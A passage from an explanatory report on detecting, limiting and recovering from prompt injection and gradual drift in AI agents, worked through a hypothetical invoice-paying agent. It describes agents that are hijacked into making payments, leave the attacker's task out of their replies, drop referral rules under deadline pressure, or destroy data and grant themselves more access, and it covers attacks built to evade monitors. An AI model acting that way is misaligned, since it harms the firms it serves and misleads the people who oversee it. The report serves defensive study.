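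The accounts agent would be a harder test because nearly all the suppliers it pays are outsiders, while only about 10% of the innocent look-alikes in AgentDrift involve an outside recipient. DriftNet's four extra numbers also would not register a planted bank account number, because it isn't an email address or a link. In 11 of the 12 hijackings that DriftNet missed, the agent's harmful actions also left no trace in those numbers.

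### What the user learns from the reply

A user might notice a hijacking without any detector if the agent's final reply mentions the extra action. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often replies do this, using 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. Another model judged whether each reply revealed the attacker's task, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of humans and a second model. The table shows the results for an older attack and for the researchers' new attack, which is designed to keep the attacker's task out of the reply.

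| Agent's model | Older attack: success rate | Older attack: successes hidden from the user | New attack: success rate | New attack: successes hidden from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 79% | 55.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 54% | 32.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 50% | 38.5% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 83% | 47.8% | 80% |

Although the older attack was not designed for concealment, at least half of its successful hijackings on every model left no sign in the reply. The new attack produced more hidden hijackings on all four models. On three of them, a smaller share of its successes was hidden, so the increase came from succeeding more often.

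Hijacked agents may not mention the attacker's task in their replies. Lee and colleagues attribute this to agents' tendency to describe the last thing they did. They examined 2,087 successful hijackings by existing attacks. In 68% of the cases where the reply omitted the attacker's task, the agent had gone back to the user's task before replying. In 71% of the cases where the reply mentioned it, the attacker's task was the last thing the agent did. An agent can therefore leave out the attacker's task without intending to deceive.

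Stopping most attacks doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to see. Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, cut the older attack's success rate against Qwen from 37.6% to 11.1%, but about 92% of the remaining successes were hidden. Even when a reply mentions the extra action, somebody has to read it, and few finance managers would read the agent's reply to every invoice.

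### When almost every run is innocent

In the DriftNet test, 45% of the runs were hijackings. The share in ordinary work is likely to be far smaller, so a larger share of alerts would be false. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs and attackers hijack 100 of them. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 95 of the hijacked runs and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only about one in 106 of these 10,094 alerts would be real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 841 hours.

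In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are hijacked, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

In the example, perfect sensitivity would produce only five more real alerts. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, but it would have to fall to about one in 10,500 innocent runs before half the alerts were real. To show with 95% confidence that a detector had reached that rate, its developers would need to test it on about 32,000 innocent runs without a false alarm.

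DriftNet's test included 947 runs without a hijacking, and 98% of its alerts were real. At the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the company in the example would receive nearly 15,000 alerts, of which 98 would be real. ActGuard's precision also depends on how common attacks are. Seven in eight of the passages its verifier flagged were malicious, but the benchmark was full of attacks. In an office where attacks are rare, most of the flagged passages could be innocent.

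The company could get fewer false alarms by checking only risky runs, such as those that change a payee's details. If there were 20,000 of these runs and they included all 100 hijackings, the detector would raise 294 alerts, and almost a third would be real. But it would miss any hijacking in the unchecked runs, such as one that leaked a document.

A second detector could check the alerts from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 190 alerts would remain, of which 90 were real. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because an innocent email about audits and transfers could fool both. False alarms disrupt the agent's work less if the response to an alert is to delete one passage rather than shut the agent down.

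### Detecting drift without an injection

Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested their detectors on injected instructions but not on agents that drifted without an injection. The "drift" in DriftNet's name refers to the effects of hijacking.

These detectors may also miss gradual drift. By Thursday of the backlog week, the accounts agent is paying invoices without purchase orders, partly because of its own earlier decisions. AttriGuard's second run would include those decisions, so it would probably propose the same payment. In ActGuard, the agent predicts its next tools, and a drifting agent would predict the payment. ActGuard's verifier would then look for an injection and find none. The runs used to train DriftNet had only 3 to 11 steps, and every harmful step followed an injection. DriftNet's developers say that its performance on longer runs, where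 drift may develop gradually, is untested.

Other researchers have studied failures that don't involve an injection. The DriftNet paper mentions a small model that detects when an agent departs from its plan without being attacked. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also describe StepShield, a collection of 9,429 coding-agent runs. In some runs, the agent itself starts doing something harmful, such as destroying data or giving itself more access, and a label marks the step where this begins. Such failures are closer to drift, but a destructive command is easier to label than a rule that an agent gradually stops applying. The cause of a known failure can also be hard to locate. In a study of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, the best automated method identified the decisive mistake only 14.2% of the time.

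To detect drift, software needs the firm's written record of the task and its limits. The record must be kept outside the agent's context, because summarizing the context could drop part of it. If the limits are precise, an ordinary program can check whether the agent has kept to them. One that compared each payment with the £5,000 referral limit would have flagged the accounts agent's first lapse on Tuesday, when it approved an invoice for £5,200. But if the finance manager had raised the limit to £6,000 and nobody had updated the record, the same alert would have been a false alarm.

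Some limits, such as an instruction to refer anything unusual, are harder to check one action at a time, so the firm could watch for a change in the agent's overall behaviour. If the agent normally refers one invoice in six, a gap of 20 invoices without a referral would probably occur by chance somewhere in a backlog of 400. A gap of 40 would have about a 4% chance of occurring, assuming each invoice is equally likely to need a referral. At 80 invoices a day, the firm could notice such a gap within half a day. The assumption would fail if the agent were working through a batch of small, routine bills, so somebody would still have to check the invoices in the gap against the rules.

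## Experiments on limiting what a manipulated agent can do

A firm can assume that some planted instruction will eventually get past both the model and the detector, and build the system so that the instruction has little effect. OpenAI advises businesses that authorisation and policy controls must keep working even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. The simplest such control is least privilege, which removes every permission the current task doesn't need.

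### Narrow permissions and short-lived tokens

The firm could lower the accounts agent's payment limit from £10,000 to £5,000, so the bank enforces part of the referral rule. It could also issue a new token for each batch of invoices, set to expire after ten minutes, so a thief who copied one would have little time to use it.

Neither change stops a planted invoice for £4,000. The agent reads the invoice while it is working, when its token is fresh, and the payment is under the limit. The firm can't remove the permission to pay invoices, because paying them is the agent's job.

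*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measured how well narrow permissions protect against this kind of attack. The researchers, working mainly at Amazon, built 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts the task in progress instead of adding a new one. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but a false claim in the buyer's evidence raises it to $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool to issue either amount.

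The researchers tested defences including Progent, in which a language model writes a policy for each task, limiting which tools the agent may use and what values it may give them. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with Progent and 17.0% without it. In the runs the researchers examined closely, two models attempted 116 harmful tool calls. Progent blocked 8 of them, all because of a value in the call rather than the tool being called.

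Tight permissions can also block legitimate work. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to coding agents that type free-form commands and reported that task completion fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models. Least privilege is still useful for blocking actions outside the task. If the accounts agent can't send email, nobody can make it email a list of suppliers' bank details.

### How CaMeL handles a poisoned invoice

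*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that restricts where the values in a tool call may come from. CaMeL builds on a proposal by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, to divide an agent's work between two models. The privileged model plans the work but never reads outside text, while the quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

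In the process that *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives. Each value has a label recording its source and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and its labels, then allows or denies it.

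Suppose the finance manager asks the accounts agent to pay today's invoices. If the firm gives the agent access to its supplier records, the privileged model could write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch today's emails from the invoices mailbox.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the supplier's name, order number, amount and account number from each.
3. Look up the purchase order and the supplier's account in the firm's records.
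4. Refer the invoice to the manager if there is no matching order, the amount is above £5,000 or the account number differs from the record.
5. Otherwise, pay the amount on the order to the account on record.

The program is written before either model opens an email. Only the quarantined model reads the hidden line in the poisoned invoice, and it can't make a payment or add a step to the program. It can still be fooled into returning the attacker's account number as the supplier's, but the program then refers the invoice to the manager because that number differs from the one on record.

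A careless plan might skip the supplier records and pay whatever account the quarantined model found. The policy is there for this case. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments:

send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted).

A value is "tainted" if it came from an untrusted source. The attacker's account number came from an email, so the interpreter would deny the payment. It would also deny payment of every legitimate invoice under the same plan, because those account numbers come from emails too. The firm can block the attack and still pay legitimate invoices only if it keeps a trusted list of suppliers' accounts and the plan takes account numbers from it.

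An attacker could still influence which of the existing steps the program takes. For instance, a fake invoice that quotes a real order number might trigger an early payment to the real supplier. CaMeL doesn't prevent this, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls branch steering.

### CaMeL's results

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the test used fixed attacks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

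CaMeL was tested with only its fixed plan, with its policies on data switched off. In that configuration, it stops an invoice from adding a payment but doesn't stop a wrong account number from entering a planned payment.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, with every agent running CaMeL, the researchers asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinator included the text it got back in its request to a third agent, whose planner trusted the whole request and also emailed the data to an outsider. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded on any model. A firm that has one agent read invoices and another pay them would need the same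 separation.

But CaMeL also lowered the task completion rate, by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a second benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks with no attacks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. A normal agent can look at a tool's output and decide what to do next, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write its program without seeing any of that output. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

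In Zhang and colleagues' test, which did use policies on data, the cost was far higher. The table shows averages over five models.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
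| ARGUS | Requires the request or apparently normal content to support each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and values | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and requires trusted values | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL's attack success rate is probably low partly because the agent left tasks unfinished. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies and trust labels, and different ones might have allowed more tasks. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another set of new cases, where CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, the detector that deletes injected commands, allowed 7.5% of attacks in that test but kept task completion at 90%.

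CaMeL also depends on tools with clearly defined inputs. *INFUSE* tested a CaMeL-style control for agents that type free-form commands, and it barely changed the attack success rate. This result applies to that control, not to CaMeL in general.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. If *z* combines *x* and *y*, then

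readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

FIDES has two basic policies. It allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and its inputs are trusted. It allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is on the reader list for its contents. The policies can be combined or relaxed for particular tools.

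When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable, which the planner can pass to other tools without reading it. The planner may also open the variable, but from then on its whole context counts as untrusted and the policies block most consequential actions. When a decision depends on outside text, FIDES can instead have a quarantined model answer a fixed question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, with only "yes" or "no". A policy can accept that answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the evaluation of FIDES didn't use this option.

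Costa and colleagues tested agents using GPT-4o on AgentDojo and counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the policies on, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them. Across the study, they excluded attacks that a policy had blocked or expressly permitted, and those that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, and how much protection this gives depends on how good the policies are.

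With no attack present, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of the failures were intended. In some banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment once the planner has read the file. The ordinary agent completed only 37.5% under the same policies, so hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, allowed the agent to complete more tasks. FIDES completed still more with o1, a stronger model.

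### Two rules for choosing an agent's permissions

A firm that buys an agent usually can't rebuild it around labels, but can choose what to connect to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent, namely access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker could plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, used this combination. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and he advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities together.

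The trifecta is about stolen data. A payment to a planted account is a different kind of harm, because the attacker receives money and may learn nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on the trifecta, covers both. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
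- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three may act only if a person approves its actions or the firm has another reliable way to check them.

The accounts agent has all three. To comply, the firm could let it read invoices only from trusted senders, though a criminal who took over a supplier's mailbox would then count as trusted. The firm could instead let the agent read anything but pay only accounts on an approved list, much like the CaMeL plan above. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, it could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

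Both rules are based on reasoning about how attacks work, and neither publication reports an experiment. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### What is known about human approval

That failure matters because both the Rule of Two and the label systems send difficult cases to a person. Many coding agents already ask for approval before they change a file or run a command. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) warns of confirmation fatigue, where people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

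Prudentia, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, tries to ask for approval less often. It gives the planner the policies that apply, so the planner can look for a route that needs no approval. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without interrupting anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia made about half as many requests as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were available.

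The accounts agent might handle 80 invoices a day. If it asks the finance manager only about the one in six that its rules require it to refer, she gets about 13 requests instead of 80 and may actually read them.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. When an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, a careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval of a single action. If the manager endorsed an invoice without noticing the white text, Prudentia would treat the planted line as trusted along with the rest.

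The experiment had no human participants; Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests and assumed that a person would allow the honest actions and stop the harmful ones. Their results show that labels can reduce interruptions, but they don't show how many bad payments a tired manager would let through at 13 or 80 requests a day. Meanwhile, some vendors are having their agents ask for approval less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans.

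The request itself can also mislead a careful approver. In NVIDIA's attack on Codex, anyone who approved the change based on its AI-written summary would also have approved the hidden delay. If the accounts agent wrote its own requests, it might tell the manager that the supplier's new details "were approved on Monday", because it had read that in the invoice.

The attacker can't alter the labels in FIDES or Prudentia, so Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the approver those labels and where the data came from. The manager would then see the account number and a note that it came from an outside email. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such a screen to future work, and it needs testing with real approvers, including busy ones.

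### Lost usefulness and the work of writing policies

The most obvious objection to these systems is that they keep an agent from finishing some of the work a firm bought it to do. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because researchers score the protected agent on what it finishes without human help, while a careful firm would need someone to check the unprotected agent's consequential actions. In their view, an agent that completes half its tasks safely and asks about the rest saves work. The argument applies to firms that would otherwise check every such action, which many firms would not do.

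A blocked action also needn't end the task. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that searches for a permitted way to continue after a block, such as obtaining a particular approval first. The losses seem to shrink with stronger models, as Peters-Gill and colleagues and Costa and colleagues both found. However, a better model still can't complete a task that the policy forbids, such as following payment instructions in an untrusted file.

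Someone also has to decide which sources are trusted and which values each tool may accept. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out data policies partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many. Costa and colleagues needed only a few general policies for all of AgentDojo, so writing policies for common office tools may take little work. Labelling a firm's own records could take longer, since one supplier file may mix details that staff verified with details copied straight from emails.

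Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to turn plain-language requirements into formal rules. Their software checks CaMeL's plan against the rules before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, the software describes how, and the planner tries again. The firm doesn't have to write formal logic, but someone who understands the business still has to confirm that each rule means what the firm intended.

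### False data and drift from a trusted instruction

A false statement can also make a permitted action go wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DRIFT's isolator cut the success rate of direct instructions to 2.4%, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A claim such as "The authorised refund total is $1,074.99" doesn't look like an attack. Against CaMeL, false claims succeeded only 1.3% of the time, because its policies checked the source of the amount, not its wording.

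Source labels work less well for free text. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted content in the body. It has to allow that content if the user wants a summary of outside emails, but one of those emails could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would send it. A firm could require trusted content as well, but then the agent couldn't summarise outside emails.

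Labels also can't reveal false information from a source the firm has chosen to trust. If the firm accepts changes of bank details from suppliers' usual email addresses, a criminal who has broken into one of those mailboxes can supply an account number that will be labelled as trusted. Zhang and colleagues class this as misinformation rather than prompt injection, and note that detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence. The firm could get that evidence by phoning the supplier on a number it already had.

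Drift is even harder to limit, because the instruction that starts it may be genuine. The finance manager did ask the agent to clear 400 invoices by Friday, so her message and a plan based on it would both count as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues state that Prudentia is not meant to prevent misread instructions or other mistakes by the model.

CaMeL's fixed plan might still help. If the program written on Monday contains the referral rules, it treats the last invoice the same way as the first, and Tuesday's approval of a £5,200 invoice can't become a precedent. But the planner could leave the rules out because of the deadline, or the firm could have it write a new, looser plan each morning.

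A rule enforced outside the model would catch both. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that nobody may isolate a computer from the network without the incident-response team's approval. Their software can reject a plan that omits this approval. The firm could similarly require the manager's approval for every payment above £5,000. The check would work whether the agent had skipped the approval because of an attacker, a deadline or a mistake. It wouldn't catch the smaller invoice for goods that never arrived unless the firm also required a delivery record before payment.

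## Responding to a compromised agent and undoing its actions

Limits on permissions and data will still let some bad payments through, so a firm needs a plan for when it finds one. The usual first step after an ordinary account takeover is to replace the credential. This works against the thief who copied the accounts agent's token, because he had no other access, but it does much less about a planted invoice.

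### What a new token does and doesn't fix

If the firm cancels the hijacked agent's token and issues a new one, the agent could pay the attacker again once it restarts. The planted line may remain in the agent's context or in notes it keeps between jobs, the invoice is still in the mailbox, and the new token allows the payment.

Rolling the agent back to an earlier point has the same weakness. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) classifies departures from a task by what the agent did and whether the cause is still present. It calls all of these "drift", including hijacking.

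- **Transient read drift:** the agent made a one-off mistake and only read things, so it can go back to an earlier point in its message history and try again.
- **Persistent read drift:** the agent changed nothing, but the cause remains, such as a poisoned document that it will read again after going back.
- **Write drift:** the agent changed something in another system, and resetting its messages doesn't change it back.

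The hijacked accounts agent has made a payment, so it falls under write drift. The invoice that caused the payment is still there.

Cancelling the token is worth doing because it stops further payments even if the agent's software keeps running. The firm should also replace any other secret the agent could have read. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises rotating every key and token that an AI integration could have accessed, then watching for misuse.

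Cancelling a token in the middle of a job can leave work half done. The firm will also need another account to reverse the agent's changes, preferably one that a person controls.

### Pausing the agent and keeping the evidence

Suppose that on 2 March the accounts agent read a fake invoice in a regular supplier's name, paid £4,000 to the attacker's account and saved the account number in its notes. It later used that number to pay two genuine invoices from the supplier, for £2,500 and £3,100. On 20 March the supplier asks where its money is.

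The firm pauses the agent, cancels its token and any scheduled payments, and calls the bank without waiting for an investigation. It also has to stop any sub-agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent creates or the chain of delegation behind them. They recommend a registry of agents and a record of each delegation, with an expiry time. A firm with those records can find every sub-agent that still has access.

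Advice differs on whether to stop the harm or save the evidence first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project on AI security, lists forensic copies "before containment". The Isle of Man centre puts stopping the harm first. The firm can largely do both, because pausing an agent and cancelling its token delete nothing. It should make the forensic copies before it resets the agent's memory or clears its conversation history, which the Coalition lists among its containment measures.

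The copies should include the system prompt, everything the agent read, its raw output, its memory, its tool logs and the model version. The Coalition stresses raw output because a model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators may be unable to recreate the output later. If the agent's software compacts long contexts, the firm has to store the full text as it arrives. The Australian-led guidance adds that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them.

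### Finding the first bad step

An investigator can start from the latest bad payment and work backward. The £3,100 payment followed a genuine invoice, and nothing else the agent read in the mailbox that day was suspicious. The account number came from the agent's notes. The note is dated 2 March, and the stored text from that day's job contains the planted line.

Engineers can check the explanation by rerunning the 2 March job with payments disabled, first with the planted line and then without it. If they use an AI system to search the logs, that system would read the planted line too. El Hamraoui and colleagues say that a recovery system must resist the content that misled the original agent. The Coalition recommends running AI-based forensic tools in an isolated environment.

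### Listing and reversing the changes

The firm now lists everything the agent has changed in any system since 2 March. The agent's own log may be incomplete, as Copilot's was in the EchoLeak attack, so investigators should also check the records of the bank, the mail server and any other system the agent could reach. The Isle of Man centre suggests asking which records the agent accessed, whether data left the organisation, and whether anyone enabled plugins or broadened permissions.

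Some changes can be reversed, which restores the earlier state. For others, the firm can only compensate for the effects.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the attacker | Ask the bank to recall the payment | Money the attacker has already moved |
| Changed a supplier's account number | Restore the old number from a change log | Payments made in the meantime |
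| Emailed personal data to an outsider | Ask for deletion and warn the people affected | Copies |
| Deleted a file | Restore it from a backup | Work done since the backup |
| Exposed a password | Replace it | Anything someone did with it first |

El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change irreversible if the agent can't restore the previous state with the tools and information it has at recovery time. Whether a change is reversible therefore depends on records as well as tools. An agent with permission to edit a supplier's account number can't restore the old number if nobody kept it. An agent may also have a tool to make a change but none to undo it.

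Restoring the whole accounting system from a backup made on 1 March would erase almost three weeks of correct entries along with the wrong ones, so the firm should correct the agent's changes individually. The firm still owes the supplier £5,600 for the two genuine invoices, whether or not it recovers the £9,600 that went to the attacker.

### Cleaning the memory and testing before a restart

In the Coalition's sample playbook for poisoned memory, responders first suspend access to the affected part and give analysts a copy. The analysts compare the suspicious entry with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it. If the attack affected how the agent plans, they reset or retrain it. The firm needs to treat the accounts agent's notes the same way, including any summary that repeats the false account number. It also has to remove the fake invoice from the mailbox, or the agent may read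 it again.

Erasing all the notes would be simpler, but it might also remove a legitimate instruction, such as one not to pay a supplier until the finance manager has spoken to them. The firm could instead restore the notes from 1 March and add back later entries once someone has checked them.

Before the restart, the firm tells the supplier and anyone else affected, makes any notification the law requires, and tests the repair. The Coalition recommends trying to reproduce the attack, but a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the planted line works 5% of the time, the firm needs 59 independent replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Testers should also try different wordings and check that the agent still pays legitimate invoices.

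The Coalition recommends a phased return with extra monitoring and management approval. For the first few weeks, the accounts agent could prepare payments for a person to release.

### What differs when the agent has drifted

Pausing the agent and copying its records are just as useful after the backlog week, but the firm won't find a planted sentence that caused the errors. The first lapse, Tuesday's approval of the £5,200 invoice, looks harmless on its own, and the agent handled many later invoices correctly. The firm would do better to check all 400 invoices against its written rules than to look for one point after which everything went wrong.

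Most of the money went to real suppliers who were owed it, so reversing every payment that broke a rule would create new problems. The finance manager could approve the valid payments afterwards and ask for refunds of the duplicates. She knows whom to ask for the money, although the victim of a planted account may not.

This agent needs a fresh context with the original rules. Deleting a suspicious passage wouldn't repair it, because its own earlier approvals had become precedents. Replacing the model while keeping the old record may not be enough either, as Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment showed. The manager's deadline also contributed to the problem, so if she still wants everything cleared by Friday, the restarted agent will be under the same pressure.

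The restart test has to be longer too, because replaying one invoice can't show whether the agent will still apply a rule after 200. The firm could run the agent on a copy of the backlog, with the same messages from the manager, and count the referrals.

### Removing an injected instruction and continuing the job

Stopping an agent whenever something looks wrong also stops its legitimate work. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tries to remove the attacker's influence and let the agent finish. The defence works before the agent takes its next action, so it can prevent a bad payment but can't reverse one already made.

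Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and carries out trial runs in which no action takes effect. In one, it replaces the user's request with a question that asks whether the returned text is trying to control the agent, and if so, which passages do this and what action they call for. The software then deletes those passages and reruns the model with the user's real request. For a planned action *a*, the main score is

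*S*(*a*) = *P*(*a* | request, original text) − *P*(*a* | request, cleaned text).

The researchers ran one trial of each kind, so each probability is either 0 or 1. A score of 1 means the agent planned the action with the original text but not with the cleaned text. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the action that the passages called for also disappears after cleaning. It can also raise one because of a trend over three tool results, or when the agent plans an action that an earlier trial linked to an injection.

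In one test, a user asked an agent to arrange a lunch. A calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email, forward the contents to an attacker and delete the sent message. The agent first planned to look up a contact and create the lunch event, and AgentSentry allowed both actions because they also appeared in the cleaned run. The agent then planned to open the unread email, but AgentSentry blocked that action because it did not appear in the cleaned run. The agent finished arranging the lunch without accessing the email.

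Zhang and colleagues ran 949 AgentDojo attack cases on each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, 26% to 39% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, when averaged over three kinds of attack. None succeeded with AgentSentry. They calculate that this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39% per model. AgentSentry also intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks.

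The best evidence for continuing the job after an alarm comes from 560 cases in the office suite with Qwen3-Max. The full system completed 92.3% of the users' tasks. A version that detected attacks in the same way but ended the job at the first alarm completed 55.4%, or 207 fewer tasks. No attack succeeded against either version.

AgentSentry did worse when more happened between the injection and its effect. In 96 longer jobs, some with instructions planted in the agent's memory, 11 attacks succeeded. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matched harmless jobs. The researchers then designed attacks specifically to defeat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, 2 got past it, both by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact. A false account number on an invoice could work the same way.

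The checks roughly doubled the time per job, from 17 to 38 seconds on harmless tasks. The added delay is short compared with an investigation, though it would affect every job the firm runs.

### Recovering after the agent has left its task

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested how to recover after an agent has gone wrong. They used AppWorld, which simulates nine apps, such as email, music and payments. They inserted a malicious instruction that gave the agent a different task, so they tested recovery from what this report calls hijacking, not from gradual drift.

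To recover, a small model begins at the step an outside detector flagged as the suspected start of the trouble and works backward, judging whether each step fits the user's task. For steps that don't, it lists any changes the agent made and uses the apps' documentation to sort them into reversible and irreversible. It stops after several acceptable steps in a row. The software then sends a report to a person if the agent changed anything, or returns the agent to an earlier point in its messages if it only read things.

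The table shows how often the agent completed its task in tests where it only read things. If the cause persisted, the recovery model also wrote a warning for the restarted agent. The trained recovery model was Granite 3.3, with 2 billion parameters, and the larger recovery model was the same model the agent ran on.

| Agent and cause | No attack | Attack, no recovery | Trained small model | Larger model |
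|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-off cause | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, persisting cause | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, persisting cause | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Recovery restored much of GPT-4o's performance. GPT-4o mini recovered less, partly because it often failed to use the warning. Without its special training, Granite recovered none of its performance in the one-off test. But each setting had only 40 tasks, and GPT-4o's score with no attack differed by 7 percentage points between the two settings, so small differences in the table mean little.

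No test covered a case like the £4,000 payment. The system doesn't reverse changes, and the researchers left that to later work. They tested how well the small model, Granite, sorts changes into reversible and irreversible, using another model as the judge. Training raised Granite's score only from 0.72 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers warn that the judge might not detect an undo function that Granite made up.

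The method would also work poorly on the backlog. It assumes that every step after the first bad one is off task, although the researchers acknowledge that real agents can alternate between on-task and off-task steps. The accounts agent mixed good payments with bad ones, so a search backward from Thursday could find several correct payments in a row and stop before reaching Tuesday.

### Official advice and the evidence for it

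Much of the advice on responding to AI incidents builds on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. According to the Coalition, the 2025 revision covers six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that such frameworks don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting are hidden. A firm that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down more than it needs to. In an abstract for an event on AI incidents (NIST, 2026), a speaker also argues that each phase of a response needs rethinking when the target is an agent.

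OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who know little about generative AI. The guide largely follows NIST's incident response phases and gives separate guidance on attacks against AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers.

The Coalition's framework is more specific about agents. Under its sample playbook for prompt injection, staff respond to an injection from web content by filtering or re-ranking the retrieved documents, alerting the security team and logging the incident, but there is no step for listing or reversing what the agent did. The framework's general workflow does include an analysis of tool use, so a firm could add the missing step.

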